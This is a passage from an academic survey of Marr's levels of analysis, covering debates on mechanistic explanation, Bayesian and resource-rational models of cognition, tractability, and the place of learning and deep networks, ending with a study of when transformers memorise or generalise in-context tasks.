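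Even the looser rule seems to have some content, because experiments could show that each cell sustains its own activity, rather than relying on feedback between cells as in Seung's model. But Egan is right that "it integrates" was informative before anyone knew how the cells did it. Kaplan told her that only some of a model's variables need to correspond to components, so partial explanations count. Given that concession, they mostly disagree about whether a partial explanation gets its explanatory force from the parts still missing from it.

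Barrett (2014), in *Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation*, argues that psychological explanations can work even when nothing is known about the neurons. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, defends models that could not be literally true of any brain, such as a model of object recognition whose links carry signals infinitely fast. Zednik expects scientists to replace such idealisations once they want the model to predict exact reaction times.

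A 1969 experiment by Saul Sternberg supports Barrett's side of the argument. Sternberg showed people a list of numbers and, after a delay, asked whether a test number had been on it. They took equally long to answer yes or no. If they had stopped searching once they found a match, "yes" should have been faster on average, so Sternberg concluded that they check the whole list every time. This explains the equal times without referring to any part of the brain. Rumana (2025) discusses the case in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, conceding that Piccinini and Craver's argument fails for some kinds of explanation but defending it for full explanations of individual pieces of behaviour. Even for these, Rumana thinks the outcome depends on whether a task exists independently of the mechanism that performs it.

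Shagrir and Bechtel believe that it does. Detecting edges would still be a task for a visual system, they write, even if human brains failed at it. They base their reply to the mechanists on this point. Neuroscientists who had traced every connection in the integrator would know how a burst of input raises the activity and how the activity persists, but they would not know why this puts the eyes in the right place until they looked at the eyes. In Shagrir and Bechtel's own example, a complete account of the circuit from the retina to the visual cortex does not explain why the circuit has to do with edges rather than colour.

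A mechanism's surroundings also determine which facts about it need explaining. Scientists spent a hundred years trying to explain animal heat, until they recognised around 1930 that it was a waste product that animals could not use to do work. Research then turned to ATP, the molecule that stores usable energy. Measuring heat and ATP would not by itself have shown which one mattered.

Mechanists can answer this by drawing the boundary of the mechanism more widely. Craver recommends looking for the larger mechanism in which a smaller one plays a role. If the eyeball and its muscles count as parts, the fit between the integrator and the eye can be determined from the parts. This works less well for stereo vision, where the larger "mechanism" would have to include the smooth surfaces of objects in the world. Shagrir and Bechtel's reply therefore succeeds against anyone who looks only inside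 the brain, but it does not show that the why question lies outside mechanistic explanation. Zednik counts that question as part of mechanistic explanation.

Their reply also doesn't support Marr's own way of working, which they call "almost arm-chair". Finding out what a system has to do often takes experiments. One study found that a bird diving into the sea could get the time to impact from how quickly the image in front of it expands, and this is not general knowledge about the physical world. Research on the mechanism can also change the account of the task. Since Marr's death, neuroscientists have found two main pathways for vision beyond the primary visual cortex, one for recognising objects and another that deals with their location or with possible actions, so what had looked like one task is at least two.

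### Reductionism and vagueness

In *Marr's Attacks*, Eliasmith and Kolbeck (2015) answer the charge of vagueness by arguing that Marr was himself attacking vagueness, along with reductionism. On their reading, he wanted to integrate the levels rather than keep them apart, with information processing and hardware each constraining theories of the other. Their example is Spaun, a large brain simulation that performs several cognitive tasks with model neurons. Such a model has to specify both the function and the cells, or it will not run. That removes one kind of vagueness, but a running model can still leave open why its function is the right one, which is the part of Marr's top level that his readers found obscure.

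The philosopher John Bickle disputes the attack on reductionism. In *Marr and Reductionism* (2015), he grants that Marr was right about the neurophysiologists of the 1970s, who described what cells did without explaining perception. But he argues that cellular and molecular neuroscientists can now explain cognition directly, by finding its causes, and that Marr's defenders need a new argument for their method. For example, an experimenter who blocks a molecule in an animal's neurons and sees a memory fail has found part of what causes memory. Bickle's position is also awkward for mechanists such as Piccinini and Craver. In 1995 he had criticised a common argument against reduction, that psychological explanations require representations and computations over their contents. *Bickle on Marr and Cognition*, a reading guide, notes that this criticism has implications for Piccinini and Craver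 as well as for Marr's defenders.

Bechtel and Shagrir reply that describing parts and their activities is not enough, because the same organisation can produce the same result with different parts. If X inhibits Y and Y inhibits X, the pair can act as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and stays on until the input falls much lower. Biologists found this pattern in gene control, and their models showed that it works over a wide range of conditions. Someone who knew only the molecules in one cell would miss why other cells behave the same way.

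Bickle is persuasive about what intervention can show. If silencing cells in the brainstem makes the eyes drift, we don't need a computational theory to establish that those cells help to hold the gaze. But describing the drift as a failure to hold the gaze already relies on knowing what the cells are for.

### Behaviour, function and purpose

In experimental psychology, Love (2015) takes the computational level to cover only which response people give to which stimulus. He adds that supporters of Bayesian models, which describe the best inference from uncertain evidence, have "repurposed" it to mean the optimal response under certain assumptions. Bechtel and Shagrir note that Marr instead wanted the level to describe the function the system actually computes, even if in idealised form.

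"Computational level" can therefore mean the behaviour that researchers observe, the function that the system computes or the purpose that the function serves. These are easy to confuse because they often coincide, but they differ in the leaky integrator. The network computes a leaky integral, and its purpose is to keep the gaze still. In a lit room, an animal can see its gaze begin to slip and correct it, so its eyes stay on the target. In the dark, the network still computes the same function, but the eyes drift and the behaviour no longer serves the purpose.

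Each meaning calls for different evidence. The animal's behavior in a lit room would suggest a perfect integrator. Researchers can discover the leak only by turning off the lights or recording from the cells, and they can call it a fault only if they know why steady eyes are useful to the animal. They need the same care with a trained artificial network, because the function it learned may differ from its training objective.

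## Bayesian models and proposals for levels in between, 1990–2020

The American psychologist John Anderson used purpose to predict behaviour as well as to judge it. In *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), he proposed that psychologists assume the mind serves its purposes as well as it can, and derive its behaviour from that assumption. He called the method rational analysis. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, quote its six steps, which are roughly these:

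1. Specify the goals of the cognitive system.
2. Build a formal model of the environment it has adapted to.
3. Assume as little as possible about limits on computation.
4. Derive the best behaviour, given the first three steps.
5. Compare it with the results of experiments.
6. If the predictions are wrong, go round again.

Anderson applied the method to how people sort things into categories. The goal is to predict what one cannot yet see, such as whether an unfamiliar dog bites. An ideal reasoner would consider every way of grouping the animals it has met and weight each grouping by its probability. But there are five ways to group three animals and over 100,000 ways to group ten. Anderson's model therefore takes the animals one at a time and keeps only one grouping. Anderson introduced this shortcut at step 3, the step that Griffiths and colleagues later wanted to move out of the computational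 level.

### Bayes' rule at the top level

Rational analysis needs a standard for reasoning under uncertainty, and most researchers took Bayes' rule:

$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(d\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here *h* is a hypothesis and *d* is the evidence. The prior, $P(h)$, is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and the posterior, $P(h\mid d)$, is its probability after. The likelihood, $P(d\mid h)$, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Suppose a driver thinks a bridge and a tunnel are equally likely to be the faster way to the airport. She then hears a traffic report that had a 35 per cent chance of being broadcast if the bridge is faster and a 15 per cent chance if the tunnel is. The posterior for the bridge is 0.175 / (0.175 + 0.075) = 0.7.

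In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater explained a classic error in logical reasoning as an efficient search for information. According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, researchers have since built Bayesian models of word learning, motor control and many other abilities. They usually presented these as theories at Marr's computational level. Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum, for example, wrote in 2007 that they wanted to understand word learning "in functional terms", without precisely describing the psychological processes.

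Cooper and Peebles (2015), in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, point out that Marr gave computational theories of parts of a person, such as the retina, whereas Bayesians often give one for a whole person doing a task. Cooper and Peebles also deny that probability has a special status at the computational level, since Marr used differential equations and other theorists have used logic.

Some Bayesian results are still impressive. Thomas Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a cake will bake in total if it has been in the oven for 45 minutes. They also collected the real distributions of baking times, film lengths, pharaohs' reigns and other quantities, and calculated the best prediction from each. People's median answers were close to those predictions.

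### Theories that fit anything

Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised the Bayesian programme in 2011, in an article that contrasted "Bayesian fundamentalism" with "enlightenment". They argued that theorists who consider only the task and its environment ignore most of the evidence, including reaction times, brain imaging and child development. In *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, Love (2015) added that when a rational account fails, theorists can change the assumed goal or environment until some rational account fits.

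If the driver takes the tunnel, a theorist can easily explain her choice as rational by supposing that she started with a prior of only 0.2 for the bridge, which lowers the posterior to 0.37. The theorist could also suppose that she dislikes heights. *Is everyone Bayes* (2011), a commentary on Jones and Love, sketches a proof that all behaviour is consistent with Bayesian rationality unless something limits the priors, likelihoods and utilities (the values a person places on outcomes).

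Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that nobody holds the view under attack, and that Bayesians already care about algorithms and neural circuits. Another commentary, *Enlightenment grows from fundamentals* (2011), accepts that researchers should add facts about mental processes to the abstract analysis, but says the abstract analysis must come first. Neither reply answers the logical objection that a modeller can adjust the prior to fit the data. The cake study is a better answer, because Griffiths and Tenenbaum took their priors from real-world measurements and could not adjust them to suit people's responses. The objection is serious for any Bayesian model whose author chose the prior after seeing the data, and much weaker where someone has measured the prior.

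Non-Bayesian models can also be adjusted to fit behaviour. Cooper, Yule and Fox (2003) had people learn to diagnose imaginary patients by asking about one symptom at a time, then tried to reproduce their behaviour with three kinds of model. The Bayesian model needed low starting probabilities and a bias towards confirming its current guess. An associative learning model needed strongly negative starting associations and some noise. A hypothesis-testing model needed a memory that faded. With these additions, all three reproduced the main effects. Cooper and Peebles use this result to argue against purely computational theories, but two of the three models were process theories, and the behavioural data did not single out either one.

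### Functions too hard to compute

A theory can also fit the data but describe a computation that no brain could carry out. Checking every subset of 60 facts, for example, takes 2⁶⁰ checks, or more than 36 years at a billion checks a second. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, van Rooij (2008) argued that if human minds have limited resources, psychologists working at the top level should consider only functions that such minds could compute in a reasonable time.

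Computer scientists usually count a problem as tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as *n*². Van Rooij thought this too strict, because it could exclude true theories. She preferred fixed-parameter tractability, which allows the time to grow very quickly with some particular feature of the problem, provided that it grows moderately with overall size. If a method takes 2ᵏ × *n* steps, where *n* is the number of facts and *k* is the number that conflict, then 60 facts with five conflicts take only 1,920 steps. A theory that relies on this method is then plausible for people who rarely face many conflicts at once.

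Van Rooij (2018) included Bayesian belief updating and Bayesian decision-making in a table of supposedly intractable theories. The table also lists theories of planning, similarity and vision that do not use probability, so intractability is a problem for ambitious computational theories in general.

Many theorists respond that people use heuristics, quick methods that usually give good enough answers. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, rejected this as an account of how people compute an intractable function. If a heuristic gives different answers from the function in some cases, people who use it are computing a different function. They recommended revising the computational theory instead.

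Whether the revision is necessary depends on what the top level is supposed to describe. If it describes the function that people actually compute, van Rooij and colleagues are right. The revision is unnecessary if the top level describes the ideal answer to a problem, which can serve as a standard even though nobody reaches it, just as perfect integration is the standard for a leaky integrator. But researchers then have to explain how people fall short of the ideal, and why they do so in that particular way.

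### The cost of thinking

Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman took on that task. Their article appeared in a journal issue on Marr's levels that grew out of a 2012 symposium in Sapporo marking thirty years since *Vision*. In *Thirty years after Marr's Vision*, Peebles and Cooper (2014) introduce the issue's eleven papers and explain the worry behind them, which was that some neuroscientists and some Bayesians were trying to do without the algorithmic level. In one of the papers, the vision scientist Barton Anderson criticised many Bayesians for not distinguishing tasks that natural selection has shaped from its by-products. That is awkward for rational analysis, because it gives no reason to expect good solutions to problems that our ancestors never faced.

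Griffiths and colleagues proposed starting with a top-level theory that leaves out all limits on computation, then adding those limits one set at a time. Each set defines an "abstract computational architecture", an imaginary machine with a few basic operations, each of which uses limited resources. The researcher works out the algorithm that best uses this machine, compares it with what people do, and then revises the machine or makes it more realistic. Griffiths and colleagues call this procedure resource-rational analysis and place the resulting models at levels between the computational and the algorithmic.

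The best algorithm is the sequence of operations *c* with the highest value of computation:

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c)=\mathbb{E}_{P(B\mid c)}\Big[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}_{P(Q,S\mid B)}\big[Q(S,a)\big]\Big]-\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

*B* stands for the agent's beliefs after it has carried out *c*, *S* for the state of the world, and *a* for an action. $Q(S,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect from taking *a* in *S*. The agent does not know *S* or *Q* for certain, so the inner average runs over the possibilities consistent with its beliefs, and "max" means it takes the action that looks best. The outer average runs over the different beliefs *c* might produce. The value of thinking is therefore the expected utility of the decision it leads to, minus the cost of the thinking.

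Suppose that the driver cannot read the posterior of 0.7 directly. She can only imagine particular states of the traffic, with the bridge faster in 70 per cent of them on average. Each imagined state is a sample. She draws a fixed number of samples, takes the route that wins in most of them, and scores 1 if it is the faster route and 0 if not. If *q* is the chance that the majority favours the bridge, her chance of being right is

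$$0.7q+0.3(1-q)$$

The second term covers the cases where she is right by luck, when the samples point to the tunnel and the tunnel turns out faster. With one sample, *q* is 0.7 and her accuracy is 0.58. With three, *q* is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, which gives an accuracy of 0.614. The last two columns below subtract a penalty for sampling.

| Samples | Chance that the majority favours the bridge | Accuracy | Net value at 0.02 a sample | Net value at 0.005 a sample |
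|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a coin toss) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.580 | 0.560 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.614 | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.635 | 0.535 | 0.610 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.480 | 0.615 |

If each sample reduces her payoff by 0.02, she should draw one and go. If each reduces it by 0.005, she should draw nine, though five are still better than three, and three better than one. The problem and its ideal answer, to take the bridge, are the same in both cases, but how she should reach an answer depends on how much effort her brain needs to produce each sample.

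This links the levels more tightly than Chater and Oaksford's argument from slow neurons, which could only rule algorithms out. A theorist who knows what resources each sample takes can pick one algorithm from a family, but must assume that the driver uses her resources as well as possible.

That assumption raises a new version of Jones and Love's complaint. Drawing three samples is optimal if each sample costs between about 0.011 and 0.017, drawing one is optimal from 0.017 to 0.08, and tossing a coin is optimal above that. A theorist who is free to choose the cost can make almost any amount of thinking look rational, so resource-rational analysis needs evidence about costs that does not come from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

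### One sample or many?

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done*, had already asked how many samples a person should take when each one takes time. Suppose that acting takes one second, drawing a sample takes another, and a right answer earns a dollar with no penalty for a wrong one. In 100 seconds, someone who guesses at random makes 100 decisions and earns about $50. Someone who draws one sample before each decision makes only 50 decisions and earns at most $50. If wrong answers cost as much as right ones earn, random guessing earns nothing on average. One sample per decision is then best if acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling.

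Vul and colleagues wanted to explain why individual answers in the cake study were scattered across the whole range of real baking times, even though the median answer was close to ideal. It was as if each person had thought of one or two cakes and answered from those. Michael Mozer and colleagues had concluded that such people are not really Bayesian. They would have accepted 20 samples per person as amounting to Bayesian inference, but not two.

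In reply, Vul and colleagues showed that a few samples often do nearly as well as the full posterior. The driver's case is close to the worst for a single sample, which leaves her at 0.58 when 0.7 was possible. Had the probabilities been 0.95 and 0.05, one sample would have given 0.905. They also tested the prediction that people should draw more samples when more is at stake. Across 25 published experiments in which people repeatedly guessed which of two options would pay off, the stakes and the effective number of samples had a correlation of 0.61 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). Resource-rational theories need this kind of evidence, because the experimenters set the stakes. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and Vul and colleagues had to infer the number of samples from people's choices.

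Their calculations also assume that people can draw samples from the correct posterior. This leaves van Rooij's problem unaddressed, because producing even one such sample may be very hard. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest another round of analysis, in which the imaginary machine can't draw a perfect sample and can only make small changes to its current guess. At each step it proposes a change and accepts or rejects it according to how probable the new guess is. After enough steps the guesses behave like true samples, but the early ones stay close to the starting point.

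If moves take time, it is better to stop early and accept some bias. Suppose each move removes a tenth of the remaining bias on average. The first ten moves then remove about 65 per cent of the initial bias, and the next ten remove only another 23 per cent. Griffiths and colleagues use this trade-off to explain anchoring, the tendency of people who start from a first guess to adjust it too little. Psychologists had long cited anchoring as evidence of irrationality. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) claim more generally that such models can reconcile people's most impressive mental skills with their apparent irrationality.

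The psychologist Michael Dawson, in *Levelling the Field*, defines a level of analysis by the question it answers, which gives a way to decide whether these proposals add new levels. Griffiths and colleagues ask a question Marr did not, which is what algorithm would be best for a machine, given its operations and the resources they use. But the answer is still an algorithm, which belongs to Marr's middle level, so their method is better seen as a way for the problem and the machine to constrain that level. Breaking "draw a sample" into smaller steps is also familiar, since McClamrock similarly broke a step of a Lisp program into the machine instructions that carry it out.

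### Starting from the algorithm

Love thinks this bridge should not start from the computational level, because if theories at that level are poorly constrained, approximations to them will be too. People also fall short of the ideal for reasons other than limited capacity. In some learning and decision tasks, more capacity or more careful thought makes them do worse. He also does not expect the number of samples each person draws to fully explain the differences between a child, an old person and a patient with brain damage.

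This is a good objection to models with a single limit, but Griffiths and colleagues allow for machines that have several operations and use several resources. Love replies that nobody would find the right set of limits by reasoning down from an ideal. He wants to start with models of the mental process and work towards the levels above and below, testing the models against behaviour and brain activity and then asking which ideal, if any, they approximate.

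His best example is also about categories. An exemplar model stores the individual examples a person has met, while a prototype model stores an average of them. Psychologists had argued for decades about which one people use in a classic task from 1978, because both models fit people's choices very well. Mack, Preston and Love (2013) scanned people's brains during the task and used machine learning to measure how well brain activity predicted changes in each model's internal state. Brain activity predicted the changes in the exemplar model better.

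The result does not prove that the brain stores examples, because model and brain may change together in response to something simpler, such as how hard an item is. It does show that data from the implementation level can separate two algorithms that behaviour could not. Griffiths and colleagues report work by Lei Shi and others showing that exemplar models can approximate Bayesian inference, using remembered examples as samples. Supporters of the two approaches could therefore end up with the same model, and would still disagree about whether its closeness to an ideal explains anything.

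Love's proposal adds no level. It changes the order of work and lets evidence from the bottom level bear directly on the middle one.

Cooper and Peebles also start at an intermediate level. They object that sampling models don't specify the mechanism that draws the samples, and that the Bayesian theory influences the account of the process but not the reverse. They propose instead a cognitive architecture, a single theory of the mind's fixed components and how they interact, within which researchers can model many different tasks. The best-known architecture is ACT-R, which Anderson developed alongside rational analysis. It has separate modules for functions such as memory and the control of goals, and it retrieves a memory according to an activation level that reflects past use and the present context. That rule can serve much the same function as a Bayesian calculation.

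Brain imaging has changed the ACT-R architecture. It once had a single store for both a person's current goal and the state of the problem, such as a half-solved equation. Scans suggested that the two kinds of information are associated with activity in different brain regions, and in 2005 Anderson split the store in two. Cooper and Peebles admit that the match between modules and brain regions is coarse, and that some regions correspond to no module.

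An architecture of this kind limits the algorithms available for any task but doesn't determine which one people use. To identify that algorithm, a related approach called computational rationality looks for the best strategy that a particular architecture allows. It differs from the resource-rational analysis of Griffiths and colleagues mainly in starting from specific psychological assumptions about the architecture rather than from abstract operations and the resources they use.

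### Two candidates for a new level

Dawson gives the architecture its own level, between the algorithm and the hardware. This level describes the basic abilities from which the algorithm is built. For example, Richard Conrad's experiments in the 1960s suggested that people hold items in short-term memory in a code based on sound, since they confused items that sounded alike. Such a code would be part of the architecture, rather than a procedure for remembering or a description of neurons.

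This proposal has a strong claim to be a level in Marr's sense, because multiple realisation holds on both sides of it: one architecture can run many algorithms, and different hardware can provide the same architecture. Marr and Poggio had already proposed a very similar level, "mechanisms", which Marr later dropped. Resource-rational analysis shows why such a level is needed, because nobody can say how much computation a step of an algorithm requires without knowing which operations are basic.

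In 1986 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke had proposed a level between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels, which he called level 1.5. It specifies the information a system draws on to compute its function, but not the steps. For example, one person might convert Celsius to Fahrenheit using a memorised table, while another knows that the answer is 1.8 times the Celsius figure plus 32. Over the range of the table they compute the same function, but they draw on different information. The second person might multiply by 9, divide by 5 and add 32, or double the figure, subtract a tenth of the result and add 32. These algorithms use the same information, so they differ only below level 1.5.

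The neighbouring levels leave Peacocke's question open too, and errors can help answer it. If the first person misremembers one entry in the table, only that conversion goes wrong, whereas if the second misremembers 32 as 30, every answer comes out two degrees too low.

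## Learning and evolution as further levels, 2012–2025

Dawson and Peacocke proposed levels between Marr's, while Poggio, who had helped to devise the scheme, wanted to add learning and evolution above them. In his 2012 revision, he called it a "surprising omission" that *Vision* does not explain how an organism learns the computations it uses, or how a species evolves them. The gap is odd because Marr's papers of 1969 to 1971 were theories of associative memory in the cerebellum, the neocortex and the hippocampus. Poggio was sure Marr would have filled the gap if he had lived longer.

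### Poggio's revised list

The main reason for the revision came from engineering. Someone who knows how to train a machine to recognise objects can build one that does it, without knowing which algorithm the machine ends up with or which constraints it exploits. If that knowledge is enough to reproduce an ability, some researchers will accept it as an explanation. Poggio thought one could even argue that a description of the learning algorithm is "deeper and more useful" than a description of what the system learned. The argument also works one step further up, since someone who knew how to evolve learning machines would not need to understand any particular learning algorithm. His new list, from the top, was:

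1. Evolution
2. Learning and development
3. Computation
4. Algorithms
5. Wetware, hardware, circuits and components

Pillow counts seven levels here because he splits the last line into three. Poggio probably would not have objected, since he called any complete list of levels arbitrary, and he and Marr had started with four.

People can produce a thing without understanding it, though. Breeders produced faster racehorses for centuries without knowing how muscles work. Poggio partly conceded this, calling the view that learning is a sufficient explanation "(often) an oversimplification" and saying that full understanding requires every level.

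He cared more about the links between the levels than about their number, and wanted theories that make predictions at all of them. His own example concerns the ventral stream, the visual pathway that recognises objects. To explain why recognition is hard, he first estimated how many distinguishable images a single object can produce. It can appear in more than 1,000 positions, more than 1,000 rotations in depth, more than ten rotations in the image plane and more than ten sizes, which gives at least 100 million images. People can tell apart perhaps 100 to 1,000 types of dog, so viewpoint causes far more of the variation than breed does.

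Poggio calculated that if an infant's visual system learns how images change as things move, and the adult's system discounts those changes, the number of examples needed to tell one face from others could fall from about 100 million to about one. The theory offers an explanation for the many layers of the visual cortex, and it predicts that the tuning of cells depends on the changes they were exposed to during development. But Poggio says learning is part of what the ventral stream is for, so in his best example learning belongs to the computational theory, even though his list places it at a level above.

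### A second column

Poggio printed two objections at the end of the paper. One came from Keith Nishihara, who had worked with Marr on the recognition of shapes. Nishihara pointed out that learning has a computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms of its own, and he drew it as a second column:

| | A visual ability | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Computational theory | Theory of stereo vision or shape recognition | Mathematics of learning |
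| Algorithm | A particular matching algorithm | A particular learning algorithm |
| Mechanism | Filtering and correlation in the cortex | Learning mechanisms in the cortex |

Nishihara's diagram fits Marr's scheme better than Poggio's list does. In Marr's scheme, each level carries out the one above it. For example, gears carry out column addition, which in turn carries out addition. Poggio's list puts learning above the computation, but addition does not carry out learning, which is the process by which a child becomes able to add.

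If an engineer copies the weights of a trained network to another computer, the copy computes the same function by the same algorithm, though nobody trained it. Marr and Poggio's stereo network was built by hand and had no training either. A researcher can explain both systems at all three levels without mentioning learning. These explanations would not cover where the weights came from, which is a different question.

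Joel Leibo, who had worked with Poggio on the theory of the ventral stream, raised the other objection. He asked whether evolution is just another learning algorithm. If so, the top two lines of the list are different answers to a question at the algorithmic level. He also could not see how anyone could completely describe a complex system at the "learning" level without radically changing what "level" means.

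Poggio's list can reasonably separate evolution from learning, because learning changes an animal's synapses within its lifetime, whereas evolution changes genes over generations and produces the machinery that learns. But producing that machinery doesn't place evolution at a higher level than learning, so Leibo's doubt about the word "level" stands. Poggio accepted that other schemes might be "logically better" than his, and said that he mainly wanted to capture what scientists now mean by understanding intelligence. For that purpose, the list is a reasonable inventory of kinds of research, and its order matters little.

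Biologists already had a scheme that includes learning and evolution without stacking them. In 1963 the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about any behaviour. Take a male bird that sings in spring:

- **Mechanism:** longer days raise his hormone levels, which act on the brain areas that control song.
- **Development:** he learned the song as a chick from adults nearby.
- **Survival value:** the song attracts mates and keeps rivals away.
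- **Evolution:** his ancestors had simpler calls, which changed over many generations.

Marr's algorithm and hardware both fall under Tinbergen's question about mechanism, and his why question is close to Tinbergen's question about survival value. Tinbergen's other two questions, about development and evolution, are the ones Poggio wanted to add. Tinbergen also separates what a behaviour is for from how it evolved, which people easily confuse because both can be called evolution. Poggio was asking about the history, for example whether intelligence grew out of associative reflexes and memories. Tinbergen's scheme does not include Marr's distinction between an algorithm and the hardware that runs it, so a researcher would need both schemes.

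### Training as the explanation

Some neuroscientists who took up deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, went further than Poggio. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), Marblestone, Wayne and Kording suggested that the brain optimises cost functions (scores to be reduced by learning) and that these differ between brain regions and over development. Blake Richards and colleagues, including Kording, proposed in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019) to explain brains as engineers explain their networks, in terms of the objective, the learning rule and the architecture (how the units are arranged and connected).

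The objective belongs at the top of Nishihara's learning column and the learning rule in the middle. The architecture belongs to both columns, because it limits what a network can learn and how the trained network runs. The objective, learning rule and architecture therefore do not correspond one-to-one to Marr's three levels.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) noted that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and nobody could explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing at those weights. They concluded that, at least for the moment, researchers understand such networks best through the rules by which they develop and learn.

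Lillicrap and Kording thought the obstacle might be permanent. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid losing by following three rules. Nobody has found anything comparable for Go, where any short list of rules leaves out a great deal that would still improve play. Object recognition seems more like Go. Engineers had not readily managed to shrink networks for a standard image-recognition test below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not make sense of even the shrunken networks. Lillicrap and Kording attributed this to the world, which is full of facts that follow from no general principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children and clowns. They expected good models to be possible where the world is simple, as with the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head turns. The neural integrator serves that reflex, and this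 simplicity may be why philosophers have found the integrator such a convenient case.

But the facts about balloons are in the data, not in the training code. The same 100 lines of code will produce a network that recognises dogs or one that recognises tumours, depending on the pictures. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledged this by dividing a theory of the brain into compact principles and data that nobody can compress. The principles alone explain why a network can learn, but very little about what it will do. Marr had complained in the 1970s that researchers had to run a program to find out whether it would handle a new case, and someone who understands only the training code has to train the network before running it.

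Lillicrap and Kording also set a very high standard for understanding a trained network. They wanted a language in which engineers could write a good Go-playing network without training it. A researcher might understand how a network does one particular thing long before anyone can write a whole network that way. Lillicrap and Kording allowed that a compact description of whole networks might come one day.

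Poggio had made much the same case for learning in a 2012 paper, but there he called deep networks "likely to be just a distraction". He took his reasons from a 1975 review by Marr, who had complained that theories of neural networks left open "what functions you want implemented, and why". A few months after Poggio's paper, a deep network called AlexNet won the main competition in image recognition by a wide margin, and deep networks soon dominated computer vision. Pillow cites the success of learning from large datasets as evidence against Marr, and doubts that this approach fits neatly into the three levels.

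Poggio was discussing theories of how the brain learns, and a network can win competitions without being such a theory. Even so, his two positions are hard to reconcile. If knowing how to learn an ability makes it unnecessary to know the algorithm, then not knowing which functions a network computes is no reason to dismiss the network.

Brains pose a further difficulty because there is no written specification of how they learn. *Beyond the reducing valve*, which adds the training data to the things a modeller can vary, cites a large comparison in which networks with quite different architectures and objectives predicted visual responses in the brain about equally well. Matching the brain's responses therefore does not show what the brain is optimising. This is another case of multiple realisation, this time in Nishihara's other column.

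### When a network memorises

With artificial networks, researchers know the recipe and can test whether it predicts what a network learns. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, did this for in-context learning, the ability of a trained network to pick up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in three settings:

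- **Balls and urns:** the network sees a series of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one.
- **Linear regression:** it sees points and their noisy values under a hidden linear rule, and predicts the value of a new point.
- **Classification:** it sees noisy items with labels, and labels one more.

In each setting the experimenters drew a fixed number of tasks, *D*, from a wider distribution and trained networks only on those. A network can then follow a memorising strategy, which works as if the current task must be one of the *D* it has seen, or a generalising strategy, which works as if it could be any task from the wider distribution.

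Suppose there were just two training urns, one with 20 per cent red balls and one with 80 per cent, and the network now gets 60 red balls in 100 draws from a new urn. Under the memorising strategy, the odds are more than a trillion to one that this is the 80 per cent urn, so the next ball has an 80 per cent chance of being red. Under the generalising strategy, if every proportion is treated as equally likely at the start, the chance is 61/102, or about 60 per cent. Generalising does much better on the new urn, but memorising does better on the training urns, and training rewards only performance on those. This raises the question of why networks ever generalise, and why some generalise for a while and then stop.

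Wurgaft and colleagues answered with rational analysis, John Anderson's method (Noah Goodman, who had helped develop resource-rational analysis, was one of the team). They treated training as Bayesian inference about which strategy to use, with a prior that favours simple strategies. The log odds in favour of memorising after *N* training steps are

$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\log 2\,\big(K_M(D)^{\beta}-K_G(D)^{\beta}\big)$$

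Here $\Delta L$ is how much smaller the memorising strategy's average error is than the generalising strategy's on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising strategies. In theory, a strategy's complexity is the length of the shortest program for it. That length can't be computed, so the team estimated it by running ordinary compression software on the code and data each strategy needs and taking the smallest result. The exponent $\alpha$ makes evidence accumulate more slowly as training goes on, $\beta$ sets how heavily complexity counts, and $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. The network's prediction should be a mixture of the two strategies, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on memorising.

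As an invented example, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\gamma\Delta L$ is 0.1 and the complexity term is 10. After 2,500 steps, $\eta$ is 5 − 10 = −5, and memorising has a weight of less than 1 per cent. After 10,000 steps the two strategies have equal weight, and after 22,500 memorising has over 99 per cent. If added tasks double the complexity term, the crossover moves from 10,000 steps to 40,000, so the delay grows faster than the complexity. With very many tasks, the two strategies also make nearly the same predictions, so $\Delta L$ shrinks towards zero and the network may never memorise.

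The real networks behaved this way, memorising when trained on few tasks, generalising when trained on many, and in between generalising first and memorising later. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, using checkpoints from 11 training runs, and never looked at the weights. They did this for 72 maps of behaviour by training time and number of tasks, varying the networks' width, input length and task dimension. The formula explained 97 per cent of the variance in the networks' predictions for linear regression, matched 92 per cent of their classifications, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with their predictions about urns. It also correctly predicted that even networks trained on many tasks would drift slowly towards memorising, which contradicted an earlier claim by Allan Raventós and colleagues.

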